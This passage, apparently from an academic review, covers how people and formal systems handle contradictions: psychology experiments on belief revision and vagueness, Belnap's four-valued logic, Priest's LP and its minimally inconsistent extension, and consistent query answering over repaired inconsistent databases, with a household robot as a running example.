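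The students revised an "if … then" premise about two to three times as often as the simple fact that accompanied it. They also revised "P or Q" and "not both P and Q" more often than the accompanying fact. Politzer and Carles therefore suspect that people more readily revise any statement that connects two others, conditional or not, because it has more ways to be wrong.

A person can end the conflict by doubting a premise, even if they haven't decided which premise is false. In Perlis's terms, they have stopped using the doubted premise as a step in planning, so their use-beliefs no longer conflict.

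### How much people change

Formal theories of belief revision usually assume that a reasoner who has to revise its beliefs should change them as little as possible. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues argue in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025) that people often change more than that. In one of their problems, the rule is that worried people find it difficult to concentrate, but a worried person concentrates without difficulty. A natural explanation is that people with good coping strategies can concentrate despite their worries. Other problems add a second rule, and the hardest contradict the consequences of both.

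The three experiments counted different things as a more than minimal revision:

| Experiment | People | Task | What counted as more than minimal | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explain the conflict | An explanation that changes or rejects a rule instead of a fact | 83% |
| 2 | 60 | Read an explanation, then keep, drop or alter each belief | Changing a rule, or more than two statements | 86% |
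| 3 | 60 | The same, with each rule replaced by several specific cases | Changing more than one statement, or more than two in the hardest problems | 67% |

In the first two experiments, a participant who changed only a single rule counted as making a non-minimal revision, because a rule covers many cases and giving it up loses more information than giving up one fact. This measure is reasonable, but Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from the classical one, under which dropping the rule and dropping the fact are equally acceptable. The 83% and 86% therefore mostly confirm, with more participants, what Elio had found about rules and facts.

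The third experiment counted the statements participants changed, so it bears more directly on whether people change too much. When one change was enough to restore consistency, participants made an average of 2.14 changes in the simplest problems and 2.87 in those with a second rule. When at most two were necessary, they made an average of 3.81.

Even so, the extra changes needn't be wasteful. Participants in the second and third experiments first read an explanation, which the experimenters said came from a trustworthy source. In at least the second experiment, the stated purpose of this was to keep participants from discarding the explanation. The explanations described disabling conditions, so they gave participants reason to doubt the rules. Someone who accepts that good coping strategies protect people from distraction has reason to doubt the claim about every worried person in the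 problem, and it would be odd to correct one case and leave the others. Several changes are more than the contradiction alone requires, but they may be about right once the explanation is taken into account.

Elio and Pelletier had already tested minimal change differently, using problems in which several situations fitted the original beliefs and several fitted the new information. They compared people's choices with four formal definitions of the smallest change, and none described what people did. Participants preferred to keep only the original sentences that had the same definite truth value throughout and to treat the rest as open. They seem to have cared more about keeping the beliefs they could still be sure of than about keeping as many as possible.

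### Contradictory cues in the brain

All these studies recorded answers people gave after thinking about a problem. *How do humans process contradictory cues*, a conference abstract from 2026, reports an attempt to measure an earlier reaction. Thirty people learned that the letter A predicted a smooth shape and the letter B a spiky one. They then saw consistent cues (AA or BB), contradictory cues (AB or BA) or a new letter (C), each followed by a shape, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

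The researchers compared two hypotheses. The first, which they derived from explosion, was that a contradictory cue makes the brain generate several incompatible predictions. The second, which they called *implosion*, was that the brain generates no clear prediction. Their main measure was the visual mismatch negativity, a change in voltage that occurs when a person sees something that violates an expectation.

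A spiky shape after AA produced this signal, and so did a smooth shape after BB. Neither shape produced it after AB or BA, which the researchers take as support for implosion. However, contradictory cues produced larger late responses than consistent cues, which the researchers interpret as extra conscious evaluation and memory work.

Thirteen of the thirty participants said they had avoided the conflict, for example by attending to only one of the two letters. When the shape violated the prediction from their chosen letter, the mismatch signal returned. But a weaker mismatch signal also occurred when the shape fitted that letter, so they had apparently only partly ignored the other one.

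A missing signal in a small sample is weak evidence that participants made no prediction, and the abstract gives no effect sizes. If smooth and spiky shapes followed AB about equally often, participants may have learned that AB predicted nothing, as they would have with any uninformative cue. The new letter C also complicates the interpretation, because it produced a mismatch signal even though nobody had learned to expect anything after it. The researchers suggest that participants treated C as a cue for possible future events, but this makes it harder to read the signal as a simple test for a prediction.

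A perceptual task like this can show whether conflicting evidence automatically creates an expectation before anyone deliberates, but not what people infer from contradictory statements, because it contains no statements. Cues A and B point to different shapes, but neither is the negation of the other. The researchers call the process reasoning because their definition includes unconscious sensory processing. If reasoning means drawing conclusions from premises, the experiment offers at most an analogy. It also doesn't test explosion in the logician's sense, which would require the brain to predict everything, not just both shapes.

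### Tall and not tall

People sometimes accept a contradiction without trying to repair it. The clearest cases involve vague words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man 180 centimetres tall, and notes that there is no absolute answer to whether to call him tall.

The philosopher David Ripley showed students seven pairs of a circle and a square, each pair a different distance apart, and asked how much they agreed that the circle both was and wasn't near the square. Agreement was highest for the middle distances, where it averaged slightly above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. A similar experiment in Alxatib and Pelletier's *The Psychology of Vagueness* used a picture of five men of different heights. Close to half of the participants accepted that the man of medium height was "tall and not tall".

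Some logicians take such answers at face value and treat the sentence as both true and false. If they are right, the people who gave these answers would be knowingly and calmly accepting a contradiction, without inferring unrelated claims from it.

Some participants accepted "tall and not tall" after rejecting both "tall" and "not tall" separately. This is strange, because someone who believed a contradiction in the ordinary sense would accept both halves. Alxatib and Pelletier explain the pattern by the different places one could draw the line for a vague word like "tall", such as 175 or 185 centimetres. On a strict reading, "he is tall" is true only if it holds wherever one reasonably draws the line, while on a loose reading it is true if it holds for at least one such line. A man of 180 centimetres is therefore neither tall nor not tall on the strict reading, but both on the loose one.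 On their account, people prefer the strict reading when it makes sense, but switch to the loose one for "tall and not tall" because the strict reading could never make it true.

Paul Égré starts from perception instead. In his model, people represent a height with some random error and compare it with a personal criterion for "tall", which can shift. The criterion is more demanding for "clearly tall" than for "tall", and Égré uses such shifts to derive how often people accept the contradiction compared with its two halves. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza depart further from standard theory in *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness*. Ordinary probability gives every contradiction a probability of zero, so they borrow the mathematics of quantum theory, in which a combined judgement can differ from what its parts would suggest.

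Under either of the first two explanations, the sentence is harmless. If "tall" has a different standard in each half, "tall and not tall" is no more contradictory than "I liked the soup and not the fish". People would show tolerance more clearly if they used both halves in later reasoning while keeping the meaning of "tall" fixed, but these experiments didn't test that. Someone deciding whether the man can walk through a low doorway needs his height in centimetres and doesn't use either half of the sentence.

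### Culture and contradiction

In 1999 the psychologists Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett proposed that tolerance of contradiction varies between cultures. They argued that Chinese people tend to think *dialectically*, looking for some truth on both sides of a conflict, whereas Americans tend to decide which side is right. In one experiment they gave students pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict. American students who read both findings became more confident in the initially more plausible one. Chinese students who read both judged the two more evenly, and gave the less plausible finding more credit than students who had read only that one.

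Neither response is obviously sensible. Reading evidence against a view shouldn't usually make a person surer of it, as it did the Americans, and a weak claim shouldn't gain support because someone has denied it.

But many of the conflicts weren't contradictions. In one pair, the first finding was that young adults who feel close to their families have more satisfying relationships, and the second was that adolescents with weaker family ties are generally more mature. Both can be true. Someone who gives each finding moderate credit is weighing evidence. Critics of Peng and Nisbett pointed out early on that this kind of dialectical thinking is compatible with formal logic.

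Later work has also cast doubt on the cultural difference. Peng and Nisbett found that Chinese students liked contradictory proverbs, such as "too humble is half proud", more than Americans did, but later researchers suggested that how poetic the proverbs sounded might explain the preference. In 2015 Hugo Mercier and colleagues reported new experiments, including tests of other explanations for two of the original experiments. Their Eastern and Western participants behaved much alike. Cultures may still differ in how politely people treat both sides of a dispute, or how readily they compromise, but such differences wouldn't show that anyone reasons from a statement and its negation.

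### Is human reasoning paraconsistent?

Anderson and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that human reasoning is paraconsistent, but Rudnicki (2020), in *Humans do not reason from contradictory premises*, concludes that it isn't.

Anderson and colleagues observe that people cope well with contradictions but AI systems built on logic don't. They suggest that human logic may have features these systems lack, whereas many researchers infer that people don't reason by logic. They note that people told "if the horses went to the watering hole, we would see their tracks" and "we see their tracks" often conclude, fallaciously, that the horses went there. But such fallacies largely disappear when the statements have no causal connection. People may therefore have a real logical ability that their thinking about causes sometimes interferes with.

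They then draw four conclusions from the experiments of Byrne, Elio, and Sharpe and Lacroix:

- People control their inferences and don't draw every valid conclusion.
- They do this by content, blocking a rule for some statements while still applying it to others of the same form.
- Their most common response to a contradiction is to reinterpret one of the statements.
- They have only a few such strategies, but these are enough for everyday life.

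The third conclusion fits "yes and no" answers and rules about causes, but when people in Elio's study gave up a definition, most only weakened it to "usually".

Rudnicki claims that people never tolerate a contradiction within one piece of reasoning that leads to a particular behaviour, though he allows that a person can hold contradictory beliefs at different times. He cites the discomfort that contradictions cause, known as cognitive dissonance, and experiments in which people first respond to a contradiction by removing or modifying one of the statements. He also argues from evolution that a contradiction is useless and, because it takes resources to process, more dangerous than having no information. He objects that the supposed examples of tolerance rarely have the form "p and not p" and are usually conditional statements, judgements of probability, metaphors, or beliefs that only seem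 incompatible.

His point about the form of the examples is good, and it handles the tall man and the findings about families well. It also weakens his own evidence, because research on dissonance mostly concerns looser conflicts, such as smoking while knowing that it is harmful. The evolutionary argument is weaker still. The household robot's two reports about the cup contradict each other, but the robot can still go to the kitchen and look in two places. With no reports, it would have to search the whole house. Removing a contradiction also takes resources. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, describes someone who picks up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture and will never think about welding again. That person has no good reason to spend effort resolving them.

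Both sides accept that people can *store* contradictory beliefs. Anderson and colleagues say that a person may do so unknowingly, and Rudnicki's claim covers only single pieces of reasoning. Some philosophers disagree, holding the principle that nobody can have contradictory beliefs. Tarnowski (2020), in *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, finds the arguments for this principle flawed, both as a description of people and as a norm.

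The two sides are also closer on *acting* than they sound. Anderson and colleagues want a reasoner that notices a contradiction and considers what to do about it, which might mean no longer trusting one of the statements. Rudnicki says people do roughly the same before they act. Both sides even rely on the same kind of experiment. When a student adds "if the battery isn't dead" to a rule about cars, Rudnicki thinks the student has refused to tolerate a contradiction, while Anderson and colleagues think the student has met one and carried on reasoning sensibly.

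Rudnicki's "never" is still too strong for the evidence, which consists of tendencies in artificial tasks. Johnston takes a harder case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić. Someone resolves for the fourth time to stop smoking. Their record is good evidence that they will smoke again, but if they sincerely resolve not to, they also seem to believe that they won't. Such a person might throw away their cigarettes for good and, as part of the same plan, promise a friend £100 if they relapse. Rudnicki could redescribe the first belief as "I will probably smoke again", but that is hard to reconcile with a sincere "I won't". He could also say that the person only intends not to smoke and has no belief about whether they will succeed. Experiments on contradiction are unlikely to settle whether people can resolve to do something without believing that they will do it, which is a question about intention.

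The real disagreement is about inference, and it is partly over terminology. A paraconsistent logic only has to block explosion; it needn't approve of contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many paraconsistent logics include the law that a statement and its negation are never both true. So people's discomfort with contradictions and their habit of removing them are not evidence that human reasoning is explosive. Rudnicki's own account, in which people stop and repair their premises instead of concluding whatever they like, is compatible with a paraconsistent logic.

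People's rules of inference could also be classical without doing any harm, if people always repair a contradiction before they infer anything from it. This is the best case for Rudnicki's view. But the repair itself takes thought. A student in Elio's experiment has to keep in mind that the key turned, that turning the key starts the car, and that the car did not start, and work out from these that the battery may be dead. That looks like a useful inference from inconsistent premises. Rudnicki could reply that the student is reasoning *about* the three statements, and has already stopped relying on at least one of them. It isn't clear what observation would show which description is right.

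The two positions are closer in later work. In *What Should the Logic Formalizing Human Cognition Look Like?*, Rudnicki and Łukowski (2024) treat the choice of a logic for human reasoning as a psychological hypothesis to be tested empirically. They conclude that such a logic should be sensitive to context and content and allow for degrees. Anderson and colleagues had also concluded that people use content to control their inferences.

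An experimenter could try to decide between the two views by giving people conflicting reports that they can neither reinterpret nor check, such as the two about the cup, and asking them right away what they conclude. Most people would presumably say that the cup is in the kitchen and conclude nothing about the stove. Anderson and colleagues could count this as paraconsistent inference from both reports. But a person who had silently replaced the reports with "it is on the table or in the dishwasher" would give the same answers. That statement is consistent, so classical logic can handle it.

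## Which logics stop a contradiction from proving everything?

A person who hears that the cup is on the table and also that it is in the dishwasher can replace the two reports with "it is in one place or the other". A program can do the same only after something has found the conflict and traced it to those two reports. Some logicians have instead changed the rules of inference so that a program can keep both reports and reason from them. Most of these logicians gave up disjunctive syllogism, one of the two rules behind explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a school of logicians in Cologne had already given it up in the late fifteenth century.

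### Belnap's computer

In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions from a database and can also draw inferences from it. Many people enter data. They are generally trustworthy but not infallible, so one person may enter a statement as true and another may enter the same statement as false. As Kapsner and Rivieccio (2023), in *The Value of the One Value*, explain, this leaves four possibilities for each simple statement:

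- *true only*: someone has told the computer that it is true, and nobody that it is false
- *false only*: someone has told the computer that it is false, and nobody that it is true
- *both*: the computer has heard that it is true and that it is false
- *neither*: the computer has heard nothing about it

To work out the value of a longer statement, it helps to think of "told true" and "told false" as two separate marks. A statement can have one of them, both or neither. "Not A" has the marks of A the other way round. "A and B" is told true if A and B both are, and told false if at least one of them is. "A or B" is told true if at least one of them is, and told false if both are. So "both" and "neither" are unchanged by "not", and the other two connectives have these tables:

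| A and B | B true only | B both | B neither | B false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true only** | true only | both | neither | false only |
| **A both** | both | both | false only | false only |
| **A neither** | neither | false only | neither | false only |
| **A false only** | false only | false only | false only | false only |

| A or B | B true only | B both | B neither | B false only |
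|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true only** | true only | true only | true only | true only |
| **A both** | true only | both | true only | both |
| **A neither** | true only | true only | neither | neither |
| **A false only** | true only | both | neither | false only |

The computer can have more information than any one of its informants. In Kapsner and Rivieccio's example, Anne reports rain in Amsterdam and Ben reports rain in Berlin. Neither has a view about the other city, but the computer can conclude that it is raining in both.

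A conclusion *follows* from some premises if every assignment of the four values that makes all the premises told true (either "true only" or "both") also makes the conclusion told true. *A Translation Method for Belnap Logic* (Rodrigues and Russo, 1998) states a second condition, that the conclusion must not be told false when none of the premises is. The results in *Belnap's Four-Valued Logic and De Morgan Lattices* (Font, 1997) imply that adding this condition doesn't change which conclusions follow. Swapping "both" and "neither" throughout leaves the truth tables unchanged, so an inference that meets either condition meets the other.

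A single assignment shows that explosion fails. Suppose A is told both true and false, while C is told only false. Then A and "not A" are both told true but C is not, so C does not follow from them. The same assignment shows that disjunctive syllogism fails, because "A or C" and "not A" are told true but C is not. Adding a disjunct remains valid, since "A or C" is told true whenever A is. The proof of explosion therefore fails at its last step, where it uses disjunctive syllogism to infer C.

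### The robot learns very little

The household robot has stored that the cup is on the table (a), that it is in the dishwasher (b) and that the stove is on (s). If "if" means "not, or", its four rules are:

- not a or not b
- not a or k, where k is "the cup is in the kitchen"
- not b or k
- not s or h, where h is "the pan is hot"

All seven sentences can be at least told true together, provided that a or b is both. Suppose a is both and the other four simple statements are true only. Then "the pan is not hot" is false only, so the robot can no longer prove it from the inconsistent reports about the cup. The robot also keeps both reports, because every premise follows from itself.

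Unfortunately, the robot can't prove that the pan is hot either. Let a, b and s each have the value both, and let h and k be false only. Each rule is then told true, because it contains the negation of something that is both, but neither "the pan is hot" nor "the cup is in the kitchen" is told true. Nobody has disputed that the stove is on, but the definition of consequence also covers assignments in which "the stove is on" is told false, and in those the rule about the stove can be told true for that reason alone.

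Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, or LP, has the same tables and the same definition of consequence but leaves out "neither". Priest introduced it in 1979 for paradoxes such as "this sentence is false", which he thinks really are both true and false. Ciucci and Dubois (2019) point out in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information* that, in terms of Belnap's computer, LP covers the case in which the sources always provide some information about each statement. LP keeps all the logical truths of classical logic, whereas Belnap's logic has none, not even "A or not A", because every statement might be "neither". This difference doesn't help the robot, since the assignment that blocked both of its useful conclusions did not use "neither".

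*From paraconsistent three-valued logics to multiple-source epistemic logic*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Ciucci and Dubois, helps to explain the failure. It treats LP's three values as the combined opinions of two observers who each have a view on everything. Suppose the first says the stove is on, the second says it is off, and both say the pan is cold. The first then supports the fact "the stove is on", and the second supports the rule "the stove is not on or the pan is hot". Neither supports "the pan is hot", so a conclusion can have no supporter even when the fact and the rule that lead to it each have one.

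### Too weak for everyday use?

The weakness is extreme for a knowledge base like the robot's, in which each sentence is a simple statement, a negated one, or several of these joined by "or". In Belnap's logic and in LP, a query of the same form that does not include both a statement and its negation follows only if it contains every part of some stored sentence. If it doesn't, we can make each part of the query false only, and make every simple statement that the query leaves out both true and false. Every stored sentence has at least one part that is not in the query, so every stored sentence is at least told true, while the query is not. The robot can therefore look up stored sentences, join them with "and", and add alternatives with "or", but it cannot combine a fact with a rule to reach a new conclusion.

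The TPTP page *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, part of a library of test problems for automated theorem provers, calls the logic "Not very useful!" because it has no proper "if". Philosophers raise the same objection against people who think some contradictions are true. According to Beall, a longstanding and very common objection is that, on such views, C no longer follows from A and "if A then C", although theoretical work depends on that step.

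One response is to give "if" its own truth table. Ciucci and Dubois discuss one named after the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, who traced it back to Jerzy Słupecki. When A is at least told true, "if A then C" has the value of C, and when A is false only, "if A then C" is true only. The robot can now combine facts and rules to conclude that the pan is hot and the cup is in the kitchen. But it cannot reason backwards from a rule. If it knows "if the stove is on, the pan is hot" and finds the pan cold, it cannot infer that the stove is off, because h might be both while s is true only. The wording of a rule also starts to matter. From "if the cup is on the table, it is not in the dishwasher", the robot derives "not b", so the dishwasher report becomes the disputed one. If the designer had written "if the cup is in the dishwasher, it is not on the table", the table report would have been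 disputed instead.

### Assuming as little contradiction as possible

Priest's own reply keeps "not, or" and changes which assignments count. In Priest (1991), in *Minimally inconsistent LP*, consistency becomes a default assumption: a statement is not both unless the premises force it to be. The test for whether a conclusion follows has four steps:

1. List the LP assignments that make every premise at least told true.
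2. For each one, note which simple statements are both.
3. Cross out an assignment if another on the list has only some of the same statements as both, and no others.
4. The conclusion follows if it is at least told true in every assignment that is left.

This resembles circumscription, with contradiction in the role of abnormality. The robot's five simple statements have 243 possible assignments in LP. Of these, 35 make all seven sentences at least told true, and two survive the third step:

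| | a (table) | b (dishwasher) | s (stove on) | k (kitchen) | h (pan hot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | both | true only | true only | true only | true only |
| Second | true only | both | true only | true only | true only |

Nothing forces s to be both, so it isn't, and the rule about the stove then makes the pan hot. The kitchen takes a little more work. In the first assignment the dishwasher report is undisputed, and the rule attached to it puts the cup in the kitchen. In the second, the table report does the same. The results compare as follows:

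| Statement | Classical logic | Belnap's logic and LP | Minimally inconsistent LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cup is on the table | follows | follows | follows |
| The cup is in the dishwasher | follows | follows | follows |
| The pan is hot | follows | does not | follows |
| The cup is in the kitchen | follows | does not | follows |
| The pan is not hot | follows | does not | does not |
| The cup is not in the kitchen | follows | does not | does not |

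Priest proved that the extension agrees with classical logic whenever the premises are consistent, and that it yields every statement only if plain LP already does. Unlike default logic and circumscription, it also tolerates a conflict between two firm facts.

The extension is nonmonotonic. If somebody now reports that the stove is off, s has to be both true and false in every assignment on the list. "Not s" can then satisfy the rule about the stove even if the pan is cold, so the robot withdraws "the pan is hot". It keeps "the cup is in the kitchen" because the new dispute doesn't involve the cup. Like any default reasoner, the robot can also be wrong without warning, since it will conclude that the pan is hot if the stove sensor is faulty and nobody contradicts it.

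Priest's system is a special case of a general framework that Arieli (1999) developed in *Multiple-Valued Logics for Reasoning with Uncertainty*. The framework starts from Belnap's four truth values or a larger set, ranks the possible assignments of those values, and draws conclusions only from the preferred ones. Several other systems in the framework also match classical logic on consistent data without letting a contradiction prove everything, and Arieli applied them to finding faults in electronic circuits.

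These systems need much more computation than the plain logics. With a knowledge base like the robot's, a program that uses plain LP only has to compare the query with each stored sentence once. In the extended logic, to show that a conclusion does *not* follow, the program must find an assignment in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, and then establish that no other assignment is more consistent. This search within a search puts the problem, in the worst case, a level of complexity above ordinary propositional reasoning, which is already hard. Each separate conflict like the one about the cup also doubles the number of surviving assignments, much as it doubled the extensions in default logic, although a program need not always list them. For languages with "all" and "some", the extended logic, like default logic, needs a consistency check that no general procedure can perform.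 Arieli responded by looking for restricted kinds of knowledge base on which the reasoning can be done efficiently.

### What "both" describes

Belnap called his values epistemic and distinguished them from what he called ontological truth. The value "both" records that people have told the computer conflicting things, such as that a cup is on the table and that it is not, and doesn't imply that the cup itself is in a contradictory state. Didier Dubois objects that Belnap's truth tables nonetheless treat these records as truth values. His paper *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* calls this a confusion between truth values and states of information, and *On degrees of truth, partial ignorance and contradiction* argues that no truth table can process ignorance and contradiction correctly.

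A simple example supports him. One camera reports that the stove is on and the window is open, and another reports that the stove is off and the window is shut. Each part of "the stove is on and the window is shut" has the value "both", so the table gives the whole statement the value "both", which should mean that some source supports it. But each camera's report rules it out. In a similar example from Ciucci and Dubois, with three sources, "a" and "b" are each in dispute, but no source implies "a and not b" and two imply that it is false. The tables give the wrong result because they combine the parts of a statement without tracking which source supports which part.

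Belnap and his collaborator Alan Anderson themselves noticed another oddity. If A is both true and false and C is neither, "A or C" is true only. It is told true because A is, and it isn't told false because nobody has denied C. So a disputed report looks undisputed once it is joined by "or" to a claim no one has discussed. Kapsner and Rivieccio acknowledge that this is an old and troubling problem. One of them has tried to fix it by adding two more values, for "contestedly" true and false.

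The natural reply to Dubois is to treat the values explicitly as records of what sources have reported. Rodrigues and Russo translate Belnap's logic into classical logic, with one formula for "A is at least told true" and another for "A is at least told false". These two formulas don't contradict each other, any more than "Anne said yes" contradicts "Ben said no", so an ordinary theorem prover can use both without proving everything. Ciucci and Dubois translate Belnap's logic into a language that can express "at least one source supports A". That language is more expressive than Belnap's, and it doesn't require the status of a compound statement to depend only on the status of its parts. This approach keeps every report and limits the effect of a conflict to the conclusions that depend on it. It seems the better tool for a system that has a record of its sources, but such records are often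 lost. Mares, in *Logic and Information*, defends joining conflicting items with "and" partly because people often forget where they learned something.

Computers that report to each other need more truth values. Suppose one computer reports to a server that a statement is only true, and another reports that the same statement is both true and false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices*, the server loses information if it simply records "both", and it needs sixteen values to represent everything it might be told. A computer that receives reports from such servers needs 65,536 values. But the inferences remain those of Belnap's original logic at every stage.

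If "both" means only that a sentence has been reported both true and false, a reasoner must still decide what to conclude about the world. Mares describes driving near Wellington past two official signs, one giving a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour and the other 70. Mares had the information that the limit was 50 and the information that it was 70, but believed neither. Driving at 50 was safe either way. Kapsner and Rivieccio imagine a harder case, in which a driver's navigation system displays three messages at a junction: straight ahead is wrong, turning left is wrong, turning left is correct. They think the driver should not rely on "left is correct", and that Belnap therefore chose the wrong definition of consequence. On their definition, a conclusion follows from premises if it is true and not also false whenever all the premises are true and not also false.

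This brings back both disjunctive syllogism and explosion. No assignment makes all seven of the robot's sentences true and none of them false, so on Kapsner and Rivieccio's definition every statement follows from them. They accept this, arguing that a wish to avoid explosion is no reason to treat disputed information as good enough. They are right about the driver, but a system can apply the driver's caution after it draws an inference. In the simplest version, it checks whether the opposite conclusion also follows. That works for "turning left is correct" but fails for the robot, because "the cup is not on the table" does not follow in any of the three logics. It follows only that one report or the other is disputed. A better check uses the two surviving assignments. In both, "the pan is hot" and "the cup is in the kitchen" are true and not false, whereas each report about the cup is true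 and not false in only one. A robot that acts only on statements of the first kind can go to the kitchen, stay away from the pan, and look for the cup without relying on either report.

### Is it still negation?

Two statements are *contradictories* if they cannot both be true and cannot both fail to be true. In LP, A and "not A" can both be true. Slater concludes in *Paraconsistent logics?* that LP's "not" produces only *subcontraries*, pairs that can both be true but cannot both fail to be, such as "some birds fly" and "some birds do not fly". If Slater is right, Priest has not shown how to tolerate contradictions, because his logic doesn't contain any. W. V. Quine had similarly objected in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) that anyone who accepts "p and not p" without accepting every other statement has merely changed the subject.

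Replying in *Paraconsistent Logics!* (1997), Greg Restall agrees that contradictions can never be true, but denies that this settles how a logician should build models. A contradiction can be true in a model that doesn't describe any way the world could be. This reply suits Belnap's computer well, since it can store two people's conflicting reports of where the cup is without anyone believing that the cup is in both places. It doesn't help Priest, who believes that some contradictions are true in the world as well as in models.

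Béziau (2006), in *Paraconsistent logic! (A reply to Slater)*, attacks Slater's argument. If "contradictory" has its classical meaning, he says, the argument is invalid, because most paraconsistent logics cannot be translated into classical logic. If each logic supplies its own meaning, he can prove that any operator that forms contradictories is classical negation, and Slater's conclusion becomes close to a tautology. The second objection seems less damaging than Béziau suggests, because Slater could welcome the proof as confirmation that a logician who wants a "not" that fully excludes what it negates must accept explosion.

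That loss of power matters in practice. Someone who tells the robot "the cup is not on the table" means to rule the table out. In plain LP the sentence doesn't do this, because "the cup is on the table" may still be both true and false. If the robot also knows that the cup is on the table or on the shelf, it can't conclude that the cup is on the shelf. In Priest's extension it can, as long as nothing else it has stored implies that the cup is on the table.

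## What can be concluded from the consistent parts of contradictory data?

Priest's logic lets the robot keep both reports about the cup, but in that logic "not A" doesn't reliably rule out A. In 1970, before Belnap's and Priest's work, the philosophers Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed keeping classical logic unchanged but applying it only to the largest consistent parts of an inconsistent set of premises. "Largest" means that adding any omitted premise would make the part inconsistent. Every classical rule is safe within such a part, but different parts can lead to different conclusions.

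Only three of the household robot's seven sentences conflict: the two reports about the cup and the rule that a cup on the table is not in the dishwasher. Leaving out any one of the three restores consistency, so there are three largest consistent parts. In all of them, the pan is hot and the cup is in the kitchen. But in the part that omits the rule, the cup is both on the table and in the dishwasher. Rescher and Manor treated all premises alike, whereas people are much surer of the rule than of either report.

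### Repairs

Database researchers usually keep the rules fixed and give up only facts. In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) asked which answers a user can rely on when the stored facts violate the database's rules. They defined a *repair* as a database that satisfies the rules and differs as little as possible from the original, and they counted an answer as consistent if it holds in every repair. If facts can only be deleted, a repair is a largest consistent part of the stored facts. The robot's data have two repairs, {a, s} and {b, s}. The stove is on in both, but the cup is on the table in one and in the dishwasher in the other.

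Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* gives the example of a table in which each supplier should have only one status. Supplier S1 has status 20, but S2 has two rows, one with status 10 and one with status 15. Deleting either of S2's rows gives a repair. S2 has a lower status than S1 in both repairs, so a user can rely on that, but not on the claim that S2 has status 10, which holds in only one.

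Other definitions of minimal change give other repairs. Some allow additions as well as deletions, so if a rule requires every order to have a customer on file and one order has none, a repair could delete the order or add the customer. Some require as few changes as possible. Wijsen describes a table with the rows a–b, c–b and c–d, in which no entry may appear twice in the same column. One repair keeps a–b and c–d, and the other keeps only c–b. If repairs must delete as few rows as possible, only the first qualifies. Counting deletions is a poor way to find the truth, however, if one faulty sensor produced both a–b and c–d.

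### Three kinds of answer

Researchers have mostly used three tests for whether to accept a statement:

- **Every repair.** The statement follows from each repair together with the rules. These are the sceptical conclusions.
- **Common part.** The statement follows from the rules and the facts that all the repairs share.
- **Some repair.** The statement follows from at least one repair together with the rules.

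Anything that passes the common-part test also passes the every-repair test, and anything that passes that one also passes the some-repair test. The robot's two repairs share only the fact that the stove is on, which gives these results:

| Statement | Every repair | Common part | Some repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pan is hot | yes | yes | yes |
| The cup is in the kitchen | yes | no | yes |
| The cup is on the table | no | no | yes |
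| The cup is not on the table | no | no | yes |
| The pan is not hot | no | no | no |

*Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2020) calls the every-repair test arguably the most natural, and it gives the answers a sensible person would give here. The test applies the cautious policy from default logic, treating every stored fact as a default. The designer no longer has to guess which entries might be wrong. But the rules must still be consistent with one another, because if they conflict, deleting facts can't help and there are no repairs.

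"The cup is in the kitchen" fails the common-part test because it follows from different facts in the two repairs, and neither fact is in the common part. In Wijsen's table, both rows for S2 give the supplier as Jones of Paris, but neither row is in the common part, so by this test the database doesn't even show that S2 exists. The every-repair and common-part tests always agree on a single stored fact, since a fact in every repair is also in their common part. They can differ on "either … or" statements, as in an example from *Consistent Query Answering for Existential Rules with Closed Predicates* (2024).

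To recover the conclusion that the cup is in the kitchen, the robot could first store everything that follows from some consistent part of its facts, and then make the repairs. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a survey, calls the results closed repairs. Nothing conflicts with "the cup is in the kitchen", so it is in every closed repair and in their common part. The drawback is that a closed repair can contain a conclusion without the only fact that supports it. If the robot also had a rule that a cup on the table means the table needs clearing, "the table needs clearing" would be in every closed repair, even the one in which the cup is in the dishwasher.

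The some-repair test, like the bold policy in default logic, accepts "the cup is on the table" and "the cup is not on the table" separately. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (2024) found that, for a common family of rule languages, the basic form of four-valued logic is even more permissive. It accepts every answer that holds in some repair, as well as some that hold in no repair.

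### Answering without listing the repairs

The number of repairs multiplies with each separate conflict, as the number of extensions does in default logic. A program can't check them one by one in a large database, but often it doesn't need to. *LinCQA* (Fan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small company database with 96 repairs. One table lists each employee's office city, and another lists each city's manager and the year the manager started. The query is for employees who work in a city whose manager started in 2020.

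Employee 0022 has two conflicting rows, one for New York and one for Chicago, but the managers of both offices started in 2020, so 0022 is an answer in every repair. Employee 0034 works in Boston, where one row says that the manager started in 2020 and another says 2021, so 0034 is an answer only in some repairs. The part common to all repairs gives no answers, because it contains neither of the conflicting rows for 0022.

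The program can get the reliable answers by running a stricter query on the unrepaired database: for which employees does every row name a city that has a manager, with 2020 in every row for that city? This is an ordinary database query, and its only answer is employee 0022. Replacing the original query with a stricter one is called *rewriting*. Arenas and colleagues had already given a rewriting method in 1999 and proved it correct for some classes of queries and rules.

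Rewriting fails for some questions that look just as simple. Suppose one table gives each employee's home city and another gives each customer's, and both tables have conflicting rows. Does some employee live in the same city as some customer? To show that the answer is "no" in at least one repair, a program has to choose one city for each employee and one for each customer so that no city is on both lists. Each choice limits the others. The problem is *coNP-complete*. A program can quickly check that a given repair makes the answer "no", but every known method for finding such a repair can take exponential time.

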